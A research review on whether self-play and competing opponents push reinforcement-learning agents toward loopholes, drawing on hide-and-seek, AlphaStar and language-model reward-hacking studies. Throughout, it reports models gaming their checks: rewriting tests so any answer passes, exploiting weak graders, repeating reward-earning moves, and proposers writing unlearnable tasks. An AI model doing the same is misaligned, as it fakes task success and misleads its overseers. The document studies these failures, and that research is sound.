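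The study is especially relevant to self-play because its patches work much like an opponent that blocks a strategy after losing to it. Whenever a strategy succeeded, the system wrote a new rule against it and added the rule to the model's next prompt. Patches alone did not help much. Compared with repeated sampling from the same untrained model, prompting with patches lowered the share of loopholes found by 11 points for the real ones and 10 points for those in the invented worlds, and raised it by only two points for the planted ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that blocking old strategies is not enough and that the model must also learn from its attempts. However, none of the four methods combines reinforcement learning with unpatched rules, so the table does not show how much the patches contributed once the model was learning.

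Other studies cover parts of the design. Deng and colleagues kept the same known loopholes and varied only the order of the training problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language models on multi-step tasks with software tools, and compares closely related models to study how reinforcement learning affects their use of exploits. A similar comparison could train copies of one model with and without a rival that also learns.

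Liu and colleagues' environments would be convenient for testing whether an opponent has to learn or only has to keep blocking what worked before. The system that writes the patches already responds to the other model's strategies, but it does not learn. Researchers could train a second version of it, rewarding it when a patch stops the other model's next strategies without forbidding legitimate ones, and then compare the two versions using the same budget.

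## Training scale and the number of episodes

The hide-and-seek agents had played hundreds of millions of games by the time they learned to surf on boxes. If self-play agents tend to train for longer than agents without opponents, researchers may credit competition with discoveries that came from the extra training.

### How much training hide-and-seek needed

Baker and colleagues report that their default agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, which took 34 hours. They give a lower figure of about 110 million episodes when describing the stages, perhaps because agents start using a strategy some time before they use it reliably.

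Some runs never got that far, even though their agents faced opponents that learned. The training algorithm updates the policy from a batch of recent experience, which by default held 64,000 chunks of ten steps each. With 32,000 chunks, training took longer but needed about the same number of episodes. With 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged, probably because a move such as dragging a ramp to a fort succeeds too rarely at first to stand out from chance in a small batch.

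The agents' progress also depended on how much information the training algorithm had. The algorithm uses a second network, the value function, to estimate an agent's future reward, and it reinforces actions that turn out better than the estimate. By default, the value function received information about everything in the arena, including objects outside the agent's view. When the researchers limited it to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of compute never progressed beyond using ramps.

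A learning opponent was therefore not enough for agents to progress through the stages. Large batches and a fully informed value function could also help a lone agent, so it should have both in a fair comparison.

Small changes to the game also had large effects on the training needed. In one variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food while out of sight, and each new pellet appeared at a random spot in a central square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to enclose the whole square after about 15 billion samples. When the sides were a fifth as long, this took about 45 billion samples, and when they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Comparing self-play in one environment with solo training in another is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the opponent.

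Seekers start surfing, or riding on boxes, at about 380 million episodes, which takes about 98 hours of training at the default speed. A team that trained for only two days would have stopped at around 187 million episodes and reported four stages, with no sign that seekers could ride boxes.

The absence of box surfing from reports on later versions of the hide-and-seek experiment is not evidence that it is rare. *SRL* measured the time to ramp defence, and found that doubling the size of the play area almost doubled that time on the same hardware. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, gave the agents the ability to fly and named two strategies that emerged: running and chasing, and fort building. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes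 four stages in a simpler arena with one box and one ramp, both of which start inside the hiders' room. If the hiders use the only box to block the door, the seeker has nothing to surf on, however long training lasts.

### Confounder or mediator

Training length could explain a link between self-play and loopholes in two ways. It is a confounder if self-play projects run for longer for reasons unrelated to the opponent, such as a larger budget, and agents find the loopholes because of the extra training. If competition itself keeps agents improving over long training, and they find loopholes as a result, then training length is a mediator.

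| Role of training length | What causes what |
|---|---|
| Confounder | A large budget leads to self-play. Separately, it leads to long training, which finds loopholes. |
| Mediator | Self-play keeps long training productive, which finds loopholes. |

Researchers usually control for a confounder by holding it constant, which here means comparing runs of equal length. But if length is a mediator, meaning that competition affects loophole-finding partly by changing run length, this comparison can hide part of competition's effect.

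Competition may prolong useful training in two ways, and comparing runs of equal length removes only the first. Developers tend to stop a run when the agent no longer improves, so they may let self-play continue longer because new strategies keep appearing. An adapting opponent may also keep the agent exploring during episodes that a lone agent would spend repeating itself, which in the toy model raises the number of episodes that count toward finding a loophole.

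Training runs of equal length suit testing whether self-play finds more loopholes per unit of experience. For comparing the chance that a run finds a loophole, it is more realistic to train with each method until a developer would normally stop.

In hide-and-seek, the decision to continue training looks more like a confounder. The researchers kept going after ramp defence emerged, although they expected no further strategies, and researchers training a single agent could have done the same. It is unclear whether the next 250 million episodes would have been as productive if the hiders had stopped learning.

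Batch size seems to determine whether competition has much effect, so in statistical terms it is a moderator. Agents with small batches trained against opponents that were also learning and still failed to reach ramp defence. An experiment at a single small scale could therefore correctly find no benefit from self-play at that scale but miss a benefit at larger ones.

### Freezing the hiders

Baker and colleagues do not report a run of equal length against opponents that had stopped learning. For such a run, researchers could start with the default agents at ramp defence, copy the shared network, and stop updating the copy that controls the hiders. They would then train the seekers for another 326 million episodes, bringing the total to the full experiment's 458 million. This would take about three and a half days at the original speed. In a control group, both teams would keep learning,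 but they would also need separate networks, since a shared network lets seekers benefit from what hiders learn about handling boxes.

If seekers in both groups learned to surf about equally often, surfing would not have depended on the hiders' learning after ramp defence. Long training from that point would be enough, although competition would still have produced the starting position.

If seekers rarely surfed against frozen hiders, the researchers would need to find out why. They could measure how much the seekers' behaviour was still changing, for example by counting how often they moved boxes and ramps in new ways. If this count fell to almost nothing after, say, 20 million episodes, a third group could train against frozen hiders with a novelty reward that kept the seekers exploring. If these seekers surfed as often as the control group, competition would have mattered because it kept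 the seekers exploring, and another source of exploration could replace it. If they kept exploring but still did not surf, the hiders' particular responses would look more important.

Frozen hiders might also have weaknesses that make surfing unnecessary. For instance, they might leave a gap in certain room layouts that seekers could learn to look for, while hiders that kept learning would probably close it. The researchers should therefore record what seekers do instead of surfing. If seekers exploit such a gap, that would support the argument that opponents push agents toward simulator flaws by blocking easier strategies.

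### When more training makes no difference

Experiments on language models provide some direct evidence about how training length affects reward hacking when there is no opponent. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found less reward hacking when models trained on easier coding problems. To check whether the easier problems had only delayed the hacking, the researchers extended every run on them from 400 to 800 steps. The models had already settled into a way of working, and their hacking rates and performance barely changed. None of the differences was statistically significant.

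The training algorithm helps to explain why this can happen. Many language-model experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem. The algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly to reinforce it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in a group of 16 exploits a loophole and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is almost 4, so the algorithm strongly reinforces a rare discovery. But if all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the algorithm reinforces nothing. This happens whether the model solves the problem honestly every time or exploits a loophole every time. An opponent that learns could prevent this by making some attempts fail again.

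In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) saw models settle on an exploit very early. They trained language models to play text versions of small grid games. In one, a boat should complete laps of a track, but it earns reward each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over one tile and never tried to complete a lap. The models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden score for progress around the track ended near 0 out of about 50.

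Before training, the models had scored poorly on both measures, so the gap came from reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies across their games. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit in another game but did not prevent it. Neither showing the model more of its past moves nor crediting individual steps more precisely helped. A small bonus for varied output changed little, and a larger one made training collapse.

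These are reward loopholes, but the pattern supports part of the mediator explanation. A lone agent can find one profitable exploit and stop exploring, after which further episodes uncover almost no new loopholes. An opponent could restart the exploration, but patching the exploit could do the same.

More experience can make a difference before a model has settled. Deng and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 64 and found that more attempts could make widespread hacking begin at an earlier training step. If a model uses an exploit in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of including it, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. However, each step with 64 attempts per problem uses four times as much experience as a step with 16, so hacking that begins at an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed less experience.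 If hacking became widespread after a third as many steps, the model would still have made a third more attempts in total.

### Discovering an exploit and amplifying it

Many attempts do not help if the model almost never produces the exploit. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in *Countdown-Code*. The model receives one file with some numbers and a target, and another with the test. It is supposed to combine the numbers to reach the target, but it can also change the puzzle or rewrite the test so that any answer passes.

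With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the models that had not to imitate 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model before applying reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, involved cheating. The models' cheating rates were still near zero when reinforcement learning began, but most models started to exploit the loophole within 100 steps. In two of the larger models, the rate peaked at 80–90%. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout.

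The main obstacle for most of these models was probably finding the exploit the first time. Once imitation had made cheating slightly more likely, reinforcement learning could amplify it quickly. Longer training might have led some of them to the exploit without examples, but a few examples got them there much faster. Hacking also began sooner in the three small models tested when the researchers raised the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% while keeping the total number of examples constant.

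The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. A 3-billion-parameter model that discovered cheating on its own changed the target to a number it could reach, while a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen the examples almost always rewrote the test.

Earlier stages of an arms race could provide stepping stones in a similar way. If so, adding episodes to solo training would not reproduce the advantage of self-play. Khalifa and colleagues also show that imitation had the same effect, so this advantage need not come from an opponent.

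### Pan and colleagues on more capable agents

Training longer is only one way to strengthen a search. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied several ways, using tasks with a single learning system. They wrote nine flawed "proxy" rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic response, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained each agent on a proxy reward and then measured its performance on the "true" reward, which represented what the designer wanted.

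| What they increased | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 | All nine rewards | True reward fell for five, and for four of those the drop was sudden |
| Training steps | *Riverraid* | Proxy reward rose, while true reward rose at first and then fell |
| Precision of the agent's actions | Traffic | Proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell |
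| Quality of the agent's observations | Pandemic | Proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell slightly |

In a simulation of cars joining a highway, the proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward favoured short journeys. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Networks beyond a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp and never merge. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway moved faster, but the true reward dropped suddenly because the car stuck on the ramp increased the average journey time. Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions.

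None of these tasks had an opponent that learned, so a sudden switch to a new strategy is not by itself a sign of an arms race, even if it looks like one of the stages in hide-and-seek. The comparison is limited, though, because the phase transitions appeared across separate agents with networks of different sizes, while the hide-and-seek stages appeared during the training of a single network.

The training-step result is the most relevant to the number of episodes, but it comes from only one task. Pan and colleagues do not count either *Riverraid* reward among the five that led to misaligned behaviour, so longer training can cause a problem that larger networks do not.

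Most of the failures were reward loopholes, but *Riverraid* also produced an environment loophole. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. They mention the bug only briefly and do not say whether larger networks found it more often.

Later studies of language models found mixed effects of size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold-like pattern in its environment, with visible hacking only in the larger models (48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion). By contrast, Çağatan and Zhao found the same back-and-forth exploit at every size they tested, starting from 1.5 billion parameters. One of their 14-billion-parameter runs escaped a different failure, in which smaller models headed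 for water instead of the goal, but other runs of that size did not.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that model size had little effect on one measure of exploitation. Its models learned to answer medical questions, and a weak grader checked their answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the grader newly accepted as met during training, the share that a panel of reference graders rejected grew at a comparable rate in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Quality as judged by the panel peaked at around step 250 in the smallest model, 200 in the middle one and 400 in the largest. By the end of training, the models scored between 0.45% and 1.81% lower than at their peaks. In this case, longer training eventually reinforced answers that exploited the grader's mistakes, but quality fell only slightly.

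There is therefore no single network size at which phase transitions generally occur. A comparison between self-play and solo training should use the same network size for both methods, and preferably be repeated at several sizes, in case one method crosses a threshold at a smaller size than the other.

### Using an exploit that is already there

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some of the broadest evidence on reinforcement learning and exploits. It tested already trained models in eight settings that offered an unintended way to score well. The models included four openly available pairs. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

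The second model used exploits more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate of 20% to 54%. The smallest increase was in a pair of OLMo models. The first had already learned from the reasoning of other models trained with reinforcement learning, so there was less of a difference to measure. Rates rose by an average of 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code.

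Letting a model reason for longer when answering had a weaker effect. All six models in this test used exploits more often at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced the rate. The two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for the highest, with no reasoning.

These experiments measure how often models use exploits that the researchers put there, whereas the hide-and-seek agents learned to surf without being told they could. In a multiple-choice setting, the prompt identifies the wrong answer that will score well. In a data-entry setting, one task file is empty, and the model can read the grading script, which checks only whether an answer exists in the right format. The researchers made most exploits easy to carry out so that they could compare weak and strong models.

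A model's ability to find loopholes is separate from its willingness to use them, and reinforcement learning could affect both. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models struggled to make progress in some of the harder settings, so they could not carry out the exploits there. Part of the increase may therefore reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness. The researchers also could not determine how much of the increase came from exploits that had earned reward during training and how much came from a general style of reasoning.

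The size of the increase varies widely between tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 used exploits 56% more often than DeepSeek V3. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the related model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had an exploit rate of 13.9%, about 23 times DeepSeek V3's rate of 0.6%. The paper describes this comparison as observational because the two models differ in everything done after the initial training, not only in reinforcement learning.

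Neither study shows how exploit rates change as training gets longer, since each compares models from before and after training or from two different training processes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether the rate rises smoothly or jumps at certain points. Researchers could find out by testing many checkpoints from a single training run. Including exploits that are not revealed in the prompt or any readable file would show when the model became able to find loopholes, as well as when it became willing to use them.

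## Opponent diversity and varied environments

Extra episodes are most useful for finding loopholes when they put an agent in new situations. In self-play, this depends partly on the opponent pool (the set of current and past policies the agent can face) and on how much the environment varies between episodes.

### What an agent can learn from each pool

The narrowest opponent pool contains only the latest rival. The agent learns to beat that rival's current strategy, and training doesn't reward it for remembering how to beat strategies the rival has dropped. Baker and colleagues used this kind of pool for hide-and-seek, where the current version of one network controlled both teams, so box surfing emerged without any past versions among the opponents.

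If the pool also includes past versions, the agent has to keep beating old strategies as well as current ones. But these versions all come from the same line of training, so the agent meets only strategies that this training has already produced.

A population of agents with different roles can produce strategies that a single line of self-play agents would never develop or would soon abandon. Some agents train to beat the whole population, while others train to find weaknesses in a particular opponent. A specialist that loses to most of the population may still expose a mistake that its target then learns to fix.

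### Cycling and forgetting

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent prefers rock. If it trains only against its latest version, it switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is no better than the first. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about its *StarCraft II* agent, attributes such cycles to forgetting. An agent may keep improving against itself while losing the ability to beat its earlier versions.

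Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent caught in a cycle keeps facing the same challenges, even if it meets them in a slightly different way each time. The agent can look as if it is still exploring because it never settles on one behaviour. Repeating the cycle gives it another chance to find a loophole by rare accident in a familiar situation, but doesn't help it find one that requires a skill from outside the cycle.

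Training against all past versions, each equally likely, breaks this pattern. Suppose the pool contains one version that plays rock and one that plays paper, and a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Paper then averages +0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the next version plays paper again. Scissors becomes the best choice only when the pool has more than two paper versions and still one rock version. The agent keeps changing its choice, but less and less often, and the pool approaches an even mix that no strategy can beat.

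In hide-and-seek, an opponent pool that includes past versions could keep a loophole closed. Even after the current seekers stopped surfing, hiders would still meet older seekers that surf, and so have a reason to keep locking the boxes.

Balduzzi and colleagues explain why self-play works in some games and cycles in others. They prove that any two-player zero-sum game in which both players have the same options is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each agent has a single rating and the higher-rated agent wins, so an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the weaker ones. In a purely cyclic game, an agent's wins against some opponents are exactly balanced by losses against others, and there is no best agent. Self-play relies on the game being close enough to transitive. Hide-and-seek gives the two sides different options, but having each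 agent play both roles makes such a game symmetric.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy have a common shape. If height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles, the shape is a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom, where agents lose to almost everyone, very wide in the middle, and narrow again among the strongest.

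The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Their proof uses artificial players that use their early moves to signal an identity number to each other. Each pair then looks up who should win in a preset table and plays on to produce that result. No sensible player would do this, but the proof shows how large a cycle the rules allow.

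To test how many opponents an agent needs, the researchers collected about 1,000 agents for each of nine real games. They started with a small population of the weakest agents, then repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while larger ones became stronger before getting stuck in a cycle. Above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost all experiments. Human players may get stuck in a similar way. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found a lot of cyclic structure at ratings between 1300 and 1700, and suggests this may be one reason players stop improving there.

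### Evidence for wider pools

Bansal and colleagues tested opponent pools of different depths in simulated sumo wrestling. At training iteration v, they drew each opponent at random from the versions between iterations δv and v. With δ = 1 the agent always met the latest version, and with δ = 0 it could meet any version since the start of training. They then matched agents trained with different values of δ against one another.

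| Opponents during training | Humanoid's average win rate | Ant's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Last 20% of versions (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| Last 50% of versions (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| All versions (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the worst results for both the humanoid and the ant, but how far back it was best to go when choosing past versions differed between them. The researchers suggest that an untrained humanoid can't stand up, so its opponent learns little from it, whereas an untrained ant is still a reasonable obstacle in a small ring. Adding more past versions therefore helps only if the agent can learn from playing against them.

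They also noticed that agents trained for a long time against one opponent became too specialized and did badly against opponents from other training runs, so they trained three policies together and drew opponents from all three. The best humanoid from this group clearly beat the best of three humanoids that had trained separately. For ants, the two methods were about equal, perhaps because separate runs produced similar ants.

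The largest experiment with different roles is AlphaStar, which reached the top human league in *StarCraft II*. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained 12 agents at once in what they call a league:

- **Three main agents**, one for each of the game's playable races, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of all kinds. The remaining 15% were mostly against past main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters.
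- **Three main exploiters** trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **Six league exploiters** looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The system regularly saved frozen copies of these agents as new opponents, and had created almost 900 after 44 days. It also periodically reset exploiters to a network that imitated human players, so that they would look for something different.

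The league matched agents more often with past opponents they were less likely to beat. It weighted each opponent by (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of winning and p is a positive constant. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 past players, but only 10% against one exploiter. If opponents were chosen uniformly, the agent would meet the exploiter in 1% of these games and gain little by fixing the weakness. With the league's weighting and p = 2, it would meet the exploiter in about 77% of them.

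Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the exploiters in a simplified version with one map and one race.

| League | Main agent's rating | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

A 284-point lead corresponds to about a 76% chance of winning a game under the paper's rating formula. The last column measures how well a league's best mix of players does against other leagues.

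An agent can have a high rating even if it has forgotten how to beat some past versions of itself. An agent trained only against its latest version was rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against past versions. But its win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

The exploiters' strategies were often narrow. The whole league had about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 involving main agents alone. The main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to exploit. Some of what the main agents learned was useful against many opponents. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, lead researcher Oriol Vinyals gives the exploiters much of the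 credit for how AlphaStar plugged a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit.

The league is much weaker evidence about environment loopholes, because it also relied heavily on human games. In the simplified version, agents trained without human data were rated 149, compared with 936 for an agent that only imitated people. During reinforcement learning, agents received a penalty for departing from the imitation policy, which would have discouraged any loophole that human players did not use. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) looks for variety in another way, using language models to write policies as computer code. Its most promising method builds a collection of policies that are both strong and different from one another.

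### What diversity should do to loopholes

Training against a wider pool of opponents should discourage exploits that work on only one opponent, since they earn little reward against the others. For the same reason, it should favour environment loopholes that work against every opponent. But it may also teach general skills that make those loopholes unnecessary.

A small example shows when each of these happens. The invented numbers give a seeker's chance of winning with each of three strategies against each of three kinds of hider.

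| Seeker's strategy | Hider leaves a gap in the fort | Hider builds a tight fort | Hider builds a tight fort and locks every box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip through the gap | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Surf on a box | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Search and climb with skill | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If every hider leaves a gap, slipping through it, the opponent exploit, works best. If half the hiders leave a gap and half build tight forts with loose boxes outside, slipping through wins 52.5% of the time on average, skill 60% and surfing 80%, so diversity favours surfing, the environment loophole. If hiders that lock their boxes are added and all three kinds are equally common, slipping through wins about 38% of the time, surfing 55% and skill 60%. Diversity then favours skill, because the hiders that lock their boxes can stop a surfer. If a share c of the hiders lock their boxes, surfing wins 80 − 75c percent of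 the time, so it wins less often than skill once c exceeds about 27%.

However, a capable seeker can look at the boxes, then surf if one is loose and search if they are all locked. Across all three kinds of hider, this would win about 73% of games, more than skill alone. A pool that contains the right counter may therefore teach the agent when to use the loophole rather than to give it up. Skill would make surfing unnecessary only if it won more than 80% of games against hiders that leave boxes loose.

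An environment loophole that beats everyone could also make the pool less diverse. Balduzzi and colleagues measure what they call effective diversity as

d = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(0, aᵢⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is agent i's score against agent j, and pᵢ is agent i's share in the population's best overall mix. In rock-paper-scissors each share is one third, and three of the nine pairings are wins worth 1, so d is 1/3. If a fourth strategy beats all the others, its share becomes 1 and d falls to zero, however varied the rest of the population is. A training method that the researchers designed to increase diversity then turns into training against the best agent, which is a form of self-play. If that agent won by using a loophole, the others would train only against the loophole until one of them found a counter.

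The same method trains each of the best agents against the ones it already beats or ties with, to build on its strengths. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this could produce a large population of specialists, each with an exploit that works on only one kind of opponent. Diversity may therefore remove opponent exploits from the strongest agent while increasing their number across the population.

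The payoff table shows which strategies training would keep, but not how hard they are to find. A league with exploiters searches in many directions, so its members might find more distinct environment loopholes even if the final main agent uses none of them. The league also uses far more experience than a single pair of agents. A fair count would include loopholes found by any member at any time and compare the total with the members' combined experience.

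None of these studies compared how often agents found environment loopholes under different opponent pools. Bansal and colleagues and Vinyals and colleagues measured how well agents played, and Baker and colleagues used only the latest opponents. A direct test would train hide-and-seek agents with each kind of opponent pool, using the same total experience, and record how often any of them surfed on boxes.

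### What happened when hide-and-seek varied less

Environment randomization means varying the layout, objects or physics between episodes. Baker and colleagues removed it from hide-and-seek step by step while keeping the batch size constant, and recorded how many stages appeared.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
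| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with hiders running away behind boxes |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with hiders running away behind boxes |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

With full variation, agents went through all six stages, including surfing. They still did so when the researchers fixed the team size, and when the researchers also fixed the number and shape of the boxes. Without walls, agents went through four stages, and without walls and with only one agent on each team, they went through two.

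The number of stages doesn't measure how many loopholes agents find. In two of the least varied settings, agents ran away with a box as a shield, which is also an environment loophole. Reducing the variation therefore replaced a loophole that took hundreds of millions of episodes to find with one that took much less skill, rather than simply making agents less likely to find a loophole.

Baker and colleagues explain that tool use is hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward. Random layouts may help by occasionally providing an easy case. For example, a hider might start in a room with one narrow doorway and a box beside it, so a single push makes a shelter. The hider could then learn to build shelters in harder layouts.

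The table cannot confirm this explanation because removing the walls takes away building material as well as variation, and no row has walls that stay in the same place. The closest comparison is the simpler single-room arena, where only the door positions varied and agents still reached four stages. That comparison is rough because the arena also had fewer objects and different rules for locking them.

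The table mostly compares layouts and provides little evidence about opponent diversity. Only the first column involves opponents, and it changes their number while the same network controls all of them. It also changes the size of the agent's own team. Without walls, a single hider may have stopped at two stages because it had no teammate to help it build, rather than because it faced fewer kinds of opponent. Separating these effects would require keeping the hiders' team the same and varying only the seekers. A test of opponent diversity would also need seekers that play differently from one another.

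Different layouts can nevertheless act like different opponents in the payoff table. A trick that depends on a door in one corner earns no reward in most random layouts, so training is unlikely to keep it. Surfing can survive randomization because it requires only a ramp and a loose box, which almost every layout in the main game has. Czarnecki and colleagues make a related point about training without opponents, where varied environments can push an agent to improve as varied opponents do.

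### Randomizing the physics

None of the rows in the hide-and-seek table include a change to the physics. A designer could vary friction, object weight or how the simulator handles collisions, so that tricks relying on exact values would stop working in most episodes.

Suppose a seeker wins 50% of its games with ordinary play. It can also launch itself off a ramp, which wins 90% of games if friction is within a narrow range and 10% otherwise. If friction is always within that range, training will favour the launch. If the designer draws friction at random and only 20% of the values fall within the range, the launch wins

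0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

of games, and training will favour ordinary play. The flaw is still in the simulator, but exploiting it in every game no longer pays.

This protection is weaker if the agent can tell what the physics is like. It might test the friction by sliding a little at the start, then launch itself if the conditions are right and play normally otherwise. If the test doesn't reduce its chance of winning, the agent wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% of games, so the loophole is again worth using. Such a strategy would need memory that lasts through an episode, which the hide-and-seek agents had.

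Randomizing friction or weight probably wouldn't stop surfing either. Agents can use the movement force that makes surfing possible whether the floor is rough or smooth. A very heavy box might be too slow to be useful for surfing, but it would also be harder to use in a fort. The designer would have to vary the rule for the movement force, and a designer who knew to do that could patch the rule instead.

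Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment with a learned copy of *Doom* gives some support to the general idea. Controllers trained in a more random copy did much better in the real game, until the randomness became too great. But the experiment added randomness to each step rather than changing the physics between episodes.

Too much variation can also prevent learning. When Bansal and colleagues always put the ball in the same place in their penalty game, the kicker learned a policy too closely tied to that position. When they varied the ball and the players widely from the start, the kicker didn't learn to kick at all. They solved this by starting with a little variation and gradually increasing it. Tests of whether randomized physics reduces loopholes should therefore also measure how well the agents play, because agents that have learned very little will also find few loopholes.

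## Open-ended training of more capable agents

The flaws in the hide-and-seek simulator existed before training began, and the agents only had to find them. Open-ended training produces new tasks or opponents without a fixed end point. With language models, a model that is also being trained often generates the new tasks. Its mistakes become part of the environment, so agents can create loopholes as well as find them.

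Much of the argument about arms races still applies when the environment is code, a set of rules or a stream of generated tasks. The main difference is that most of the flaws are in the checker, the program or model that decides whether an attempt has succeeded, rather than in the physics. A bug in the checker creates an environment loophole, while a checker that measures the wrong thing creates a reward loophole. Most of the documented failures in language-model self-play are reward loopholes or borderline cases between the two types.

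### Rivals, task generators and designers who patch

At least three kinds of counterpart, with different incentives, can adapt to an agent: a rival, a model that learns to generate or evaluate tasks, and a designer who patches loopholes.

| Counterpart | What earns it a reward | Is it an arms race? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival agent | Beating the agent | Yes, as long as both sides have counters left to learn |
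| Task generator that learns | Tasks that the agent often fails but sometimes solves | Partly, because the generator earns nothing if the agent always fails |
| Evaluator that learns | Usually agreement with human labels or test results | Only if it also earns reward for catching what the agent does |
| Designer who patches | Nothing in the training process | No, though the agent may face similar pressure |

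A task generator has mixed incentives because its reward is higher when the agent fails more often, but it also needs the agent to succeed occasionally. An evaluator that learns only from human labels is a changing standard rather than an opponent, because it would improve in the same way whatever the agent did.

A designer's patches to an environment are not an autocurriculum in the strict sense, because only the agent is being trained. The designer responds to the agent's strategies much as an opponent would, but is trying to make the environment match its intended rules and can stop at any time.

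### How a language model trains on its own tasks

*CompassPlay* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. A proposer, also called a challenger, writes a task.
2. A solver attempts the task several times.
3. A verifier, such as a program that runs code, marks each attempt right or wrong. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate, s.
4. Training reinforces the solver's correct attempts.
5. The proposer receives a reward that depends on s, and training updates it too.

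The proposer and solver can be the same model with different prompts. In an early example, *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model wrote and solved coding tasks without outside training data.

The proposer's reward determines what kind of task it learns to write. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares several reward rules, which depend on the solver's success rate, s. In the Absolute Zero system, the proposer receives 1 − s unless the solver always fails. In the R-Zero system, it receives 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for repeated questions. The bug-planting agent in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* receives 1 − 1.8s for a valid bug, or −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it.

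| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.575 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

All three rules discourage impossible tasks, but none accounts for why the solver fails. Suppose a proposer writes questions whose answers depend on a coin flip the solver cannot see. The solve rate would stay near one half no matter how capable the solver became. Under R-Zero's rule, the proposer would earn most of the available reward without teaching the solver anything.

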